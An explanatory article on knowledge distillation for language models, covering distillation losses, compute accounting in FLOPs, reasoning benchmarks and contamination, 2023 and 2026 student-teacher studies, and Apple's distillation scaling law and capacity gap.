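# Knowledge distillation and reasoning performance per unit of compute, compared with training from scratch and fine-tuning

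## What distillation is and how its compute is counted

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the usual aim is for it to keep most of the teacher's ability but need much less compute to run. Developers of large language models use distillation at several stages of training, and it has become one of the main ways to make small models that reason well. Reasoning well here means only that a model can work through a math problem, science question or programming task over many steps and reach the right answer.

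Distillation competes with other uses of the same compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute could train a model from scratch on more text, fine-tune an existing model on worked solutions, train it by trial and error, or have it learn from a stronger model. Which option produces the best reasoner depends heavily on whether the count includes the compute used to build the teacher and, for the many students that start from an existing model, the large amount already used to train that model. If the count leaves these out, a student can seem to need little compute when other developers did most of the computation.

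### How language models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The next-token loss is the penalty for each token, equal to the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that token. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is awkward to use as an assistant.

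Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but replaces the huge collection with a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as math problems with full solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a checker or another model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets only one grade, however long it is, so the model learns little from it. As the AI company Thinking Machines explains in its post *On-Policy Distillation*, a model that answers "21" and gets no reward learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake.

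### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the standard form of distillation. The three worked on image and speech recognition at Google, where the most accurate systems were often averages of many networks and too slow to serve large numbers of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that one small model could be trained to mimic such an ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued that much of a trained model's knowledge is in the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers. For example, a model is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. They called the teacher model's full set of probabilities "soft targets", in contrast to the "hard target" of the correct label.

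For example, suppose a language model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "divide", "take" and "multiply", and the text to continue is "To get the speed from the distance and the time, we". The next token in the training text is "divide". Ordinary pre-training treats "divide" as right and the other two tokens as equally wrong. A good teacher model might instead give "divide" a probability of 64%, "take" 35% and "multiply" 1%. "Take" gets a much higher probability than "multiply" because the sentence could correctly continue "take the distance and divide it by the time", whereas "multiply" would begin a mistake.

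Student A gives the tokens 64%, 35% and 1%, the same as the teacher. Student B swaps the last two, giving 1% to "take" and 35% to "multiply". Both have a next-token loss of −ln 0.64 = 0.45, because that loss uses only the probability of "divide". The distillation loss takes the negative logarithm of the student's probability for every token, weights each by the teacher's probability, and adds the results. It is 0.70 for student A and 1.91 for student B. Distillation needs only one line of text to correct student B about "multiply", whereas training on real text alone would need many similar sentences.

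The difference of 1.21 between the two losses is the KL divergence between the teacher and student B, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The remaining 0.70 is the teacher's own uncertainty, which no student can remove. Forward KL, used here, averages over the tokens the teacher would pick, so it penalizes a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the tokens the student would pick, so it penalizes the student for writing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Student B scores 1.21 on both, but the two can differ. A student C that gives "divide" 98% and the other two tokens 1% each has a forward KL of 0.97, because it gives "take" so little probability, but a reverse KL of only 0.38, because nearly everything it writes is also likely under the teacher. Thinking Machines describes reverse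 KL as "mode seeking" because the student can settle on one good way of answering and leave out the rest.

Hinton and his co-authors added a temperature, T, and divided all the logits by it before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher values flatten the distribution. At T = 2, the teacher's 64%, 35% and 1% become 53.6%, 39.7% and 6.7%. Flattening helps when the teacher is nearly certain, because the useful differences are then between tiny probabilities. The teacher might assign one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and assign another 2 the reverse, but numbers that small barely affect the loss. Teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student uses a temperature of 1 afterwards. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly,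 as Caruana's group had done.

When the correct answers are available, the student can learn from both sources at once:

total loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × T² × distillation loss

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct labels than on the soft targets. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large Apple study of language models, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got statistically similar results when they dropped the real text from the loss (λ = 1). A temperature of 1 gave them the best students.

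In early tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting, while the large one had several. Stronger evidence comes from a student network that never saw a 3 during distillation. After a correction to one number, its built-in bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

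In a speech recognition experiment, a model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of the test frames correctly. Training on the same 3% with soft targets raised this to 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data. The student needed little data because its soft targets came from a teacher that had already trained on the full dataset. Counting only the student's data leaves out the teacher's, and the same accounting problem comes up with language models.

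### Where the teacher comes in

Developers of language models use a teacher at different stages of training. In distillation pre-training, the student is trained on ordinary text to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, either alone or combined with the actual next token as a target. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its simplest form, a vocabulary shared by the teacher and student.

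Off-policy distillation needs only the teacher's text. The teacher generates answers, often including its reasoning traces (the step-by-step working before the final answer), and the student fine-tunes on them as if they were human-written examples. Each token is a hard target, but many samples together reflect the teacher's probabilities. Thinking Machines notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on it has the same objective as matching the full probabilities. In a small example from *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) collected almost 6,000 questions from research papers, generated answers with the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B, and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B on them. The student gained 2.8 percentage points on questions with a definite answer and 10.6 points on telling true mathematical claims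 from false ones.

Off-policy distillation needs only the teacher's text, so it also works on a competitor's model, which has made it contentious. *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using its Claude models as teachers without permission. In such cases, the teacher's owner has already paid for the training, so the student's developer pays at most for the answers.

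On-policy distillation means training the student on text that it wrote itself, with the teacher scoring each token.

### Counting the compute

The common unit for all these methods is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most cases:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

compute for reading or writing text ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

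Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the compute per token for running and training a model from the structure of the network. In a forward pass, which processes the token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much compute, bringing the total to about 6 FLOPs per parameter. In a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, as many large models now do, only the active ones count.

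Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens of text, learning to match the probabilities of a teacher with 8 billion parameters that was itself trained on 160 billion tokens. The compute used can be counted in four ways.

| Bill | Rule | Example (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Student training | 6 × student parameters × student tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Teacher inference | 2 × teacher parameters × tokens it scores or writes | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
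| Teacher training | 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| Answers after release | 2 × student parameters × tokens written | 2 × 10¹³ for a 10,000-token answer |

The student's own training makes up about 1.5% of the combined compute for student training, teacher inference and teacher training. A fair comparison with ordinary pre-training gives both methods the same number of FLOPs, so the result can depend on which of these are counted. If only the student's training counts, the baseline is a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on the same 20 billion tokens. Including teacher inference raises the baseline to about 73 billion tokens, and including the teacher's training as well raises it to about 1.35 trillion. The same distilled student could easily beat the baseline trained on 20 billion tokens and lose to the one trained on 1.35 trillion. There are good arguments for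 leaving out the teacher's training, for example when the teacher already exists or will serve many students. Busbridge and colleagues work out what follows from each choice.

The compute reported for a fine-tuned student can also leave out its pre-training. Suppose the 1-billion-parameter student starts as a base model pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens and is then fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens of teacher text. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the pre-training took a thousand times as much. A claim that such a student learned to reason for a few dollars may be true only of the fine-tuning.

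A single answer takes negligible compute next to the other items, but the total grows with every user. In the example, 6 million answers take as much compute as training the student. The 8-billion-parameter teacher would need eight times as much for answers of the same length, and this saving is the main reason to want a small model. Busbridge and colleagues note that serving a language model over its lifetime typically takes significantly more compute than pre-training it. A student that writes much longer answers than the model it is compared with loses part of the saving.

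Both rules are approximations that leave out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignores attention because it typically took under 10% of the compute in the models of the time. Its share is larger for long reasoning traces. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, for a model of standard shape with an internal width of 4,096, attention adds about 20% to the compute for a 10,000-token text and about 65% at 32,000 tokens.

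FLOPs are also an imperfect guide to how much time or money a method takes. A teacher can score all the tokens in a finished text in parallel, while a model generating text has to produce its tokens one at a time. Thinking Machines points out that a FLOP count therefore overstates the time and money scoring takes in practice.

### Measuring reasoning

Most of the evidence on distillation and reasoning comes from a few tests. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students. According to Vals AI's *AIME* page, each year has two papers of 15 problems, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the median contestant solves four to six of the 15. MATH-500 has 500 problems from an older and mostly easier collection of competition mathematics.

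GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing yields 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question was included only if two independent experts answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts failed. Across the wider GPQA set, experts scored 65%, while non-experts scored 34% even with more than half an hour of web access. LiveCodeBench tests programming with problems that Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected from three contest websites. A solution counts only if the program passes a set of hidden tests.

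The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right with a single attempt. Researchers often let the model try each problem several times and report the average, which makes the figure steadier without making the test easier. Pass@k is more generous, since it counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts, counting the c correct ones and computing, for each problem,

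pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With one correct answer in four attempts, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 50% and pass@4 is 100%. Their coding model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The hundred attempts cost a hundred times the inference compute, and the higher score is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt was right.

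AIME scores need particular care because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on MATH-500. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run each model four times per problem and calculate confidence intervals by treating each answer as an independent random event, with the model's accuracy as the probability of a correct answer. For a model that scores 70% on one year's AIME, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way, and a single run would double that margin. A lead of three or four points on AIME is therefore weak evidence that one training method beats another.

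Contamination can also inflate test scores. Old test problems are widely available online, and a model trained on them may recall the answers. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected, and one scored about 40 points higher. Eight of the 2025 problems also closely resembled problems already online. LiveCodeBench dates every problem so that testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model scored much lower on problems published after about that date. Distillation can also spread contamination, because a teacher that has memorized a test problem can include the solution in the text it generates for the student.

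By late 2026, the strongest models score close to the maximum on these tests. The best AIME score on the Vals AI list, which combines the 2024 and 2025 problems, was 98.13% in April 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page with 96.3%, compared with the 39% GPT-4 scored when the test came out. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index as saturated. VentureBeat reported that it had already removed AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues judged the collection behind MATH-500 largely saturated. MathArena has also replaced its competition problems with research-level questions, on which Dekoninck and colleagues report 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 54% for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

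The older tests can still show differences between small student models, and scores still had plenty of room to rise when most of the research on distilled reasoning began. On the same Vals AI list, the 2024 versions of GPT-4o score between 12% and 14% on AIME.

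## Small students against much larger models in 2023

Claims that a small distilled student can beat a model hundreds of times its size go back to at least 2023. In May of that year, "Distilling Step-by-Step!" reported that a student with 770 million parameters had beaten a teacher with 540 billion. Later that month, "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reached a negative conclusion about students trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers. The two results are compatible because they come from very different kinds of student.

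### A 770-million-parameter student against PaLM

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues aimed to build small models that each do one task well. Their teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Their students were T5 models, from an older Google family, with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

In the usual form of distillation for a single task, the student learns only the teacher's answers. Hsieh and colleagues also trained the student on the teacher's reasons, which they call rationales. To collect them, they gave the teacher, PaLM, a prompt with about ten worked examples, each consisting of a question, a rationale and an answer, followed by a new question. *Distilling step-by-step* (Hsieh and Lee, 2023), a summary for Google's research blog, gives the example of a question about where Sammy might go to be among people. The options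 include a race track, a desert and populated areas, and the rationale explains that only populated areas have many people.

The student then trains on two tasks at once:

total loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

Both terms are next-token losses, with the label loss measured on the right answer and the rationale loss on PaLM's rationale. The weight λ sets how much the rationale loss counts. A tag in front of each question determines whether the student writes an answer or a rationale. After training, users need only the answer tag, so the student can answer without writing out any reasoning. Training on rationales therefore changes the student's parameters without adding to the compute per answer.

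The 220-million-parameter student did worse when Hsieh and colleagues trained it to write the rationale and then the answer as one text, which is the more obvious design. It scored 43.5% on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 49.6% for the two-task version and 43.6% for ordinary fine-tuning without rationales.

For each of the four datasets, the table shows the accuracy of the 220-million-parameter student after training on all the human-labeled examples, and the size of student that Hsieh and colleagues needed to beat PaLM.

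| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | With rationales | Student that beat PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 549,367 | 88.4% | 89.5% | 220 million |
| ANLI | The same, with harder examples | 16,946 | 43.6% | 49.6% | 770 million |
| CQA | Commonsense questions | 8,766 | 62.2% | 63.3% | 11 billion |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 720 | 62.6% | 65.5% | 770 million |

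Rationales also reduced the number of examples the student needed. With rationales, the smallest student outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on each full dataset with only 12.5% of e-SNLI, 25% of ANLI, 75% of CQA and 80% of SVAMP. The best-known result is on ANLI, where the 770-million-parameter student beat PaLM with 80% of the training data, or about 13,600 examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same student struggled to match PaLM even on the full dataset. On e-SNLI, the smallest student beat PaLM with only 0.1% of the data, or about 550 examples. Hsieh and colleagues plot PaLM's scores but don't give the numbers, so readers can only estimate the margins.

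### A tuned specialist and a prompted generalist

In all these comparisons, the student had been tuned for the one task being tested, while PaLM was a general-purpose model that saw about ten examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Thousands of labeled examples can teach a student a lot about a dataset that ten can't, such as where its annotators draw the line between a sentence that contradicts another and one that is merely unrelated.

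On e-SNLI, a small model could also match PaLM through ordinary fine-tuning, without any rationales, although it needed more than 0.1% of the data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the rationales added between 1.1 and 6.0 percentage points to the smallest student's scores. The gain of 2.9 points on SVAMP amounts to about six problems, since the test set has only 200.

In one baseline, Hsieh and colleagues supplemented PaLM with a 220-million-parameter T5 fine-tuned on top of its outputs, and their distilled students still outperformed it. They didn't fine-tune PaLM itself. They acknowledge in a footnote that tuning a small number of the large model's parameters might do better, but they left out such methods because of the resources required.

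Hsieh and colleagues also trained students without human labels, using PaLM's own answers and rationales. An 11-billion-parameter student beat PaLM on three of the four datasets. It fell short on SVAMP but caught up after they added about 2,300 unlabeled problems from another collection. This is better evidence for distillation than the results with human labels, because the student no longer had access to correct answers that PaLM lacked. However, it was still a specialist, and it was 14 times the size of the student in the best-known result.

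Hsieh and colleagues count training examples and the size of the final model, but not FLOPs. By the usual rules of thumb, each token that PaLM reads or writes takes about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOPs, as much as training the 770-million-parameter student on about 230 tokens. The student trained for at most 10,000 steps of 64 examples, which is about 47 passes over the ANLI examples it needed. Even if the two tasks doubled the compute for each pass, generating the rationales probably took more compute than training the student. This comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train T5 and PaLM. The student saves compute when it is used, because it needs about 700 times less per token than PaLM and doesn't have to write a rationale before each answer.

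### What the student lost

A specialist may also lose abilities that the original model had. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. Their students were Flan-T5 models, T5 models that Google had already fine-tuned to follow many kinds of instructions. The teacher was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family that the researchers presume has at least 175 billion parameters.

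They had the teacher write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 training questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They kept only the solutions that reached the right answer, about 130,000. Unlike the students in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, these students learned to write out their working before answering.

Fu and colleagues also trained the student on some of the teacher's probabilities. OpenAI's service gave them the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, which usually covered nearly all the probability. The teacher and student split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to align the two sets. Where one teacher token matched exactly one student token, the student learned from the probabilities, and elsewhere it learned from the text alone. The student's loss fell faster than when it trained only on text, but its final accuracy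 was similar.

All the students improved on GSM8K. The 11-billion-parameter student rose from 16.1% to 27.1%, and the 760-million-parameter student rose from 6.9% to 20.2%, above the larger model's score before specialization. Averaged over GSM8K and three other sets of math problems, the largest student scored 40.8%, compared with 36.0% for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 also averaged 36.0% before specialization, so the student's lead over LaMDA is weaker evidence for distillation than it seems. The teacher averaged 78.9%.

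To measure general ability, Fu and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 26 difficult tasks that includes working out dates and judging causes. The 11-billion-parameter student's score dropped from 47.4% to 19.6% when it was asked to answer directly, and from 41.8% to zero when it was asked to reason step by step. In the training runs they tracked, the step-by-step score collapsed almost immediately, while the math scores were still rising.

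Fu and colleagues explain this as a limit on capacity, arguing that a small model has to give up general ability to gain a special one. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they trained the students only on math, and a model can forget other skills from lack of practice. The students had also probably stopped giving answers in a usable form, since they scored zero on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks are multiple choice and guessing would score well above zero. Some of the lost ability may therefore have been recoverable. As trained, though, the students were somewhat better at grade-school math and much worse at most other things.

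### Students that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers who wanted a cheap replacement for ChatGPT tried to copy its general ability by fine-tuning openly available models on its answers. Some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

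"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used three students: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's open model LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The researchers trained them on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord servers. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They paid nothing to generate the teacher's text because other people had already asked ChatGPT the questions.

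About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality surprised them at first.

However, training on the broad ChatGPT data didn't improve the students on any of the three standard benchmarks, and sometimes made them worse. The benchmarks were MMLU for general knowledge and problem solving, Natural Questions for factual questions, and HumanEval for programming. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

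The students' style had misled the raters. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so in 81%, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the student gave an answer with the same layout as ChatGPT's, including an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss that. Replacing the human raters with GPT-4 didn't solve the problem, because its judgments showed the same pattern.

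More imitation data barely changed the ratings or the benchmark scores, but a larger base model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues therefore argued that developers of open models should focus on improving base models. In their view, a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Fine-tuning a model to repeat facts it didn't learn in pre-training may teach it to guess.

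The amounts of compute make this plausible. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on 150 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Gudibande and colleagues estimated that the imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, so pre-training would have taken about a thousand times as much compute. They thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from such a weak base model would need a dataset much closer in size to the pre-training data, and imitation would then no longer take so little compute.

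### Narrow tasks and worked reasoning

Gudibande and colleagues also ran an experiment that largely reconciles the two results. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the students on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter student's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT, whereas training on the much larger and more varied set of conversations had lowered it. They call such task-specific training "local" imitation and cite *Distilling Step-by-Step!* as an example, so they never disputed that a student could come close to a large model on a single task.

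The kind of text also matters. The ChatGPT data consisted mostly of ordinary conversations with unchecked answers. Fu and colleagues used worked solutions to math problems and discarded those with wrong answers. Because the two groups also used different base models and tests, comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the worked steps.

Two experiments from 2026 isolate it better. *The Distillation Game* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on math questions with either just the answers or reasoning traces from one of three commercial models. The student scored 3.4% on GSM8K when trained on answers alone, and between 51.8% and 54.8% when trained on traces. Much of this difference probably comes from what the student writes during the test, because a student trained to give only the answer doesn't write out the steps. The traces helped far less on the harder MATH collection, with scores of 12.1%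 to 16.3% compared with 11.3% for answers alone.

The gap is smaller when the teacher's answers are fuller. The teacher in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) is GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model that shows its final response but not its reasoning. Training on these responses raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's GSM8K score from 27.2% to 42.8%. Adding reconstructed reasoning for the same questions and responses raised it to 51.8%. On MATH-500, the student's score rose from 15.0% to 23.4% and then to 29.8%.

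Training on worked reasoning therefore makes a student better at math, which Gudibande and colleagues hardly tested, but it doesn't supply the general knowledge their students lacked. The base model also matters. The students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that beat GPT-4o at math in 2025 learned from long reasoning traces, but they also started from much stronger base models than the first LLaMA.

### A specialist from 2026

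Small specialist models still beat much larger general models, but the comparisons still need the same care. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained models to choose software tools for a request, such as one for booking a flight and another for finding a hotel. The teacher was Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, and the largest student was Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion.

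The benchmark, ToolBench G3, supplied 21,361 training requests and the correct tools for each. Maverick removed the tools each request didn't need, split the requests into steps and wrote reasoning that led to the correct choices. A test request counted as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter student succeeded on 20.5% of test requests. Fine-tuning on Maverick's text raised this to 36.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 41.5%. Maverick's best score was 30.6%.

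Maverick got more help than PaLM had in 2023. Zhou and colleagues gave it worked examples in the prompt and tried four ways of searching for tools, the most successful of which let it search up to six times before answering. But they did not train it on the task, while the student had trained on thousands of requests from the same benchmark, with correct answers filtered in the same way as those in the test. Maverick scored only 10.1% when it used the procedure the student had learned.

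Some of the student's skill carried over to other collections of tools. Without further training, it beat Maverick on three of them, but on TaskBench, which covers quite different kinds of tasks, Maverick scored 80.6% and the student 72.8%. The 8-billion-parameter student is about a fiftieth of Maverick's size but needs roughly half as much compute per token, because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters on each token. The smallest student, with 1.7 billion parameters, needs about a tenth as much compute per token as Maverick and still scored 37.6% on ToolBench G3.

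## Apple's scaling law: distillation against pre-training at equal compute

The 2023 studies compared a student trained for one task with a general-purpose model, and they did not count most of the compute. In February 2025, Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary pre-training at equal FLOPs. They worked out whether a developer with a fixed amount of compute and a target model size should train the model on a teacher's probabilities or on text alone.

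If a good teacher model already exists, distillation produces a better model than ordinary pre-training with the same compute, up to a certain amount of compute, after which pre-training catches up. If the developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary pre-training is generally the better use of the compute.

### The experiments

Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. All the models shared a basic design and trained on the English part of C4, a large collection of web pages. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, without the actual next token as a target. Teacher and student trained on different parts of C4, so no student learned from text its teacher had already seen.

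The researchers measured each model's average next-token loss on C4 text held back from training. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 10%. They wanted to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from model size and the amount of training. Fitting one for distillation requires varying the student and the teacher separately, so they ran three sets of experiments.

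To see how a student's size and training affect its performance, Apple's researchers took six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters. Each teacher had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found best for a given amount of training compute. They distilled each teacher into students of many sizes at four fixed compute budgets, so within each budget, larger students trained on fewer tokens.

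To measure the teacher's effect, the researchers fixed four students, with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and varied the teacher. They again used four compute budgets, splitting each in different ways between teacher size and training length. Finally, they combined ten teachers with students of five sizes, training each size for at least four different lengths, to cover as wide a range as possible.

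The distillation law was fitted to 697 runs, and the matching law for ordinary pre-training was fitted to 73. Both predict the measured losses to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used in the fit.

### Two formulas for the loss

For ordinary pre-training, Busbridge and colleagues use this formula:

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers estimate it at 1.22. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The term with N shrinks as the model gets larger, and the term with D shrinks as the model trains on more text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.24. Training the same model on unlimited text would lower the predicted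 loss only to 2.08.

For a distilled student, the formula starts from the teacher's loss and adds a shortfall:

L_student = L_teacher + L_teacher^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_teacher / (d₁ × L_ordinary))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

N and D are the student's number of parameters and training tokens, and L_ordinary is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary pre-training on the same number of tokens. As in the first formula, the last factor makes the shortfall smaller for a larger or longer-trained student. The factor L_teacher^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The part in square brackets, with its negative exponent, compares the teacher with what the student could achieve alone. It is close to one when the teacher is much stronger and close to zero when the teacher is weaker, in which case the student ends up with almost exactly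 the teacher's loss.

The formula leaves out the teacher's size and number of training tokens because Busbridge and colleagues found that teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, whether the teacher was small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. This makes sense, since the student learns from the teacher only through its probabilities, but the evidence comes from one family of models trained on one dataset. Teachers from different developers could have the same loss and still be good at different things.

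### The capacity gap

Under this formula, a better teacher can produce a worse student, a result known as the capacity gap. The table uses the published coefficients to predict the loss of a 1-billion-parameter student distilled on 100 billion tokens from each of five teachers. Ordinary pre-training on the same number of tokens would give a loss of 2.24.

| Teacher's loss | Shortfall | Student's loss |
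|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 1.8 | 0.41 | 2.21 |
| 1.6 | 0.65 | 2.25 |

The student would do better without the weakest teacher. The best results come from a teacher with a loss of about 2.0. Past that point, the shortfall grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and at 1.6 the student has lost the whole benefit of distillation. The last two rows are rough estimates, because they go beyond the teachers in the study and the difference between 2.20 and 2.21 is smaller than the formula's error. But the effect also appeared in the study's direct measurements, where students improved with better teachers up to a point and then got worse.

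Apple's researchers explain the gap with a simplified mathematical model in which teacher and student each build an answer from a list of components. The teacher can use the first m components and the student the first n, and each has a limit on the total weight it can assign. While m is below n, giving the teacher more components helps the student. Once m is above n, the teacher puts some of its weight on components the student doesn't have, which leaves less for the shared ones, and the student copies those smaller weights.

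A test with small networks on an artificial puzzle showed the same pattern, with the student first improving and then getting worse as the teacher got wider. The student also eventually got worse when the researchers kept the teacher's width fixed and trained the teacher on more data. The gap between teacher and student is therefore in learning ability, which depends only partly on size. Earlier work had found that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. According to Busbridge and colleagues, this is a special case that holds when every teacher has the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters.

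The capacity gap seems to be less regular when students learn from reasoning traces. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students taught by Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters. On some tasks the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, but the effect varied with the task and the set-up. A developer therefore can't choose a teacher for reasoning using Apple's formula alone.

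### Four ways to charge for the teacher

To compare the two methods at equal compute, Busbridge and colleagues add up the cost of the whole process:

total FLOPs ≈ 3 × F(student) × student tokens + a × F(teacher) × student tokens + b × 3 × F(teacher) × teacher tokens

F is the compute for one forward pass on one token, or roughly twice the number of parameters. The three terms are student training, teacher inference and teacher training. The switches a and b are each 0 or 1, which gives four scenarios. The researchers use a more exact value of F, which includes attention and the final step of scoring every token in the vocabulary. Both take up a larger share of the compute in small models.

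In the best case, the teacher requires no additional compute, because it already exists and its probabilities are already stored. In the teacher inference scenario, the teacher exists but still has to score the student's text. In the teacher pre-training scenario, the developer trains the teacher but stores its probabilities and reuses them for so many students that scoring takes almost no compute per student. In the worst case, the developer must both train the teacher and run inference for just one student.

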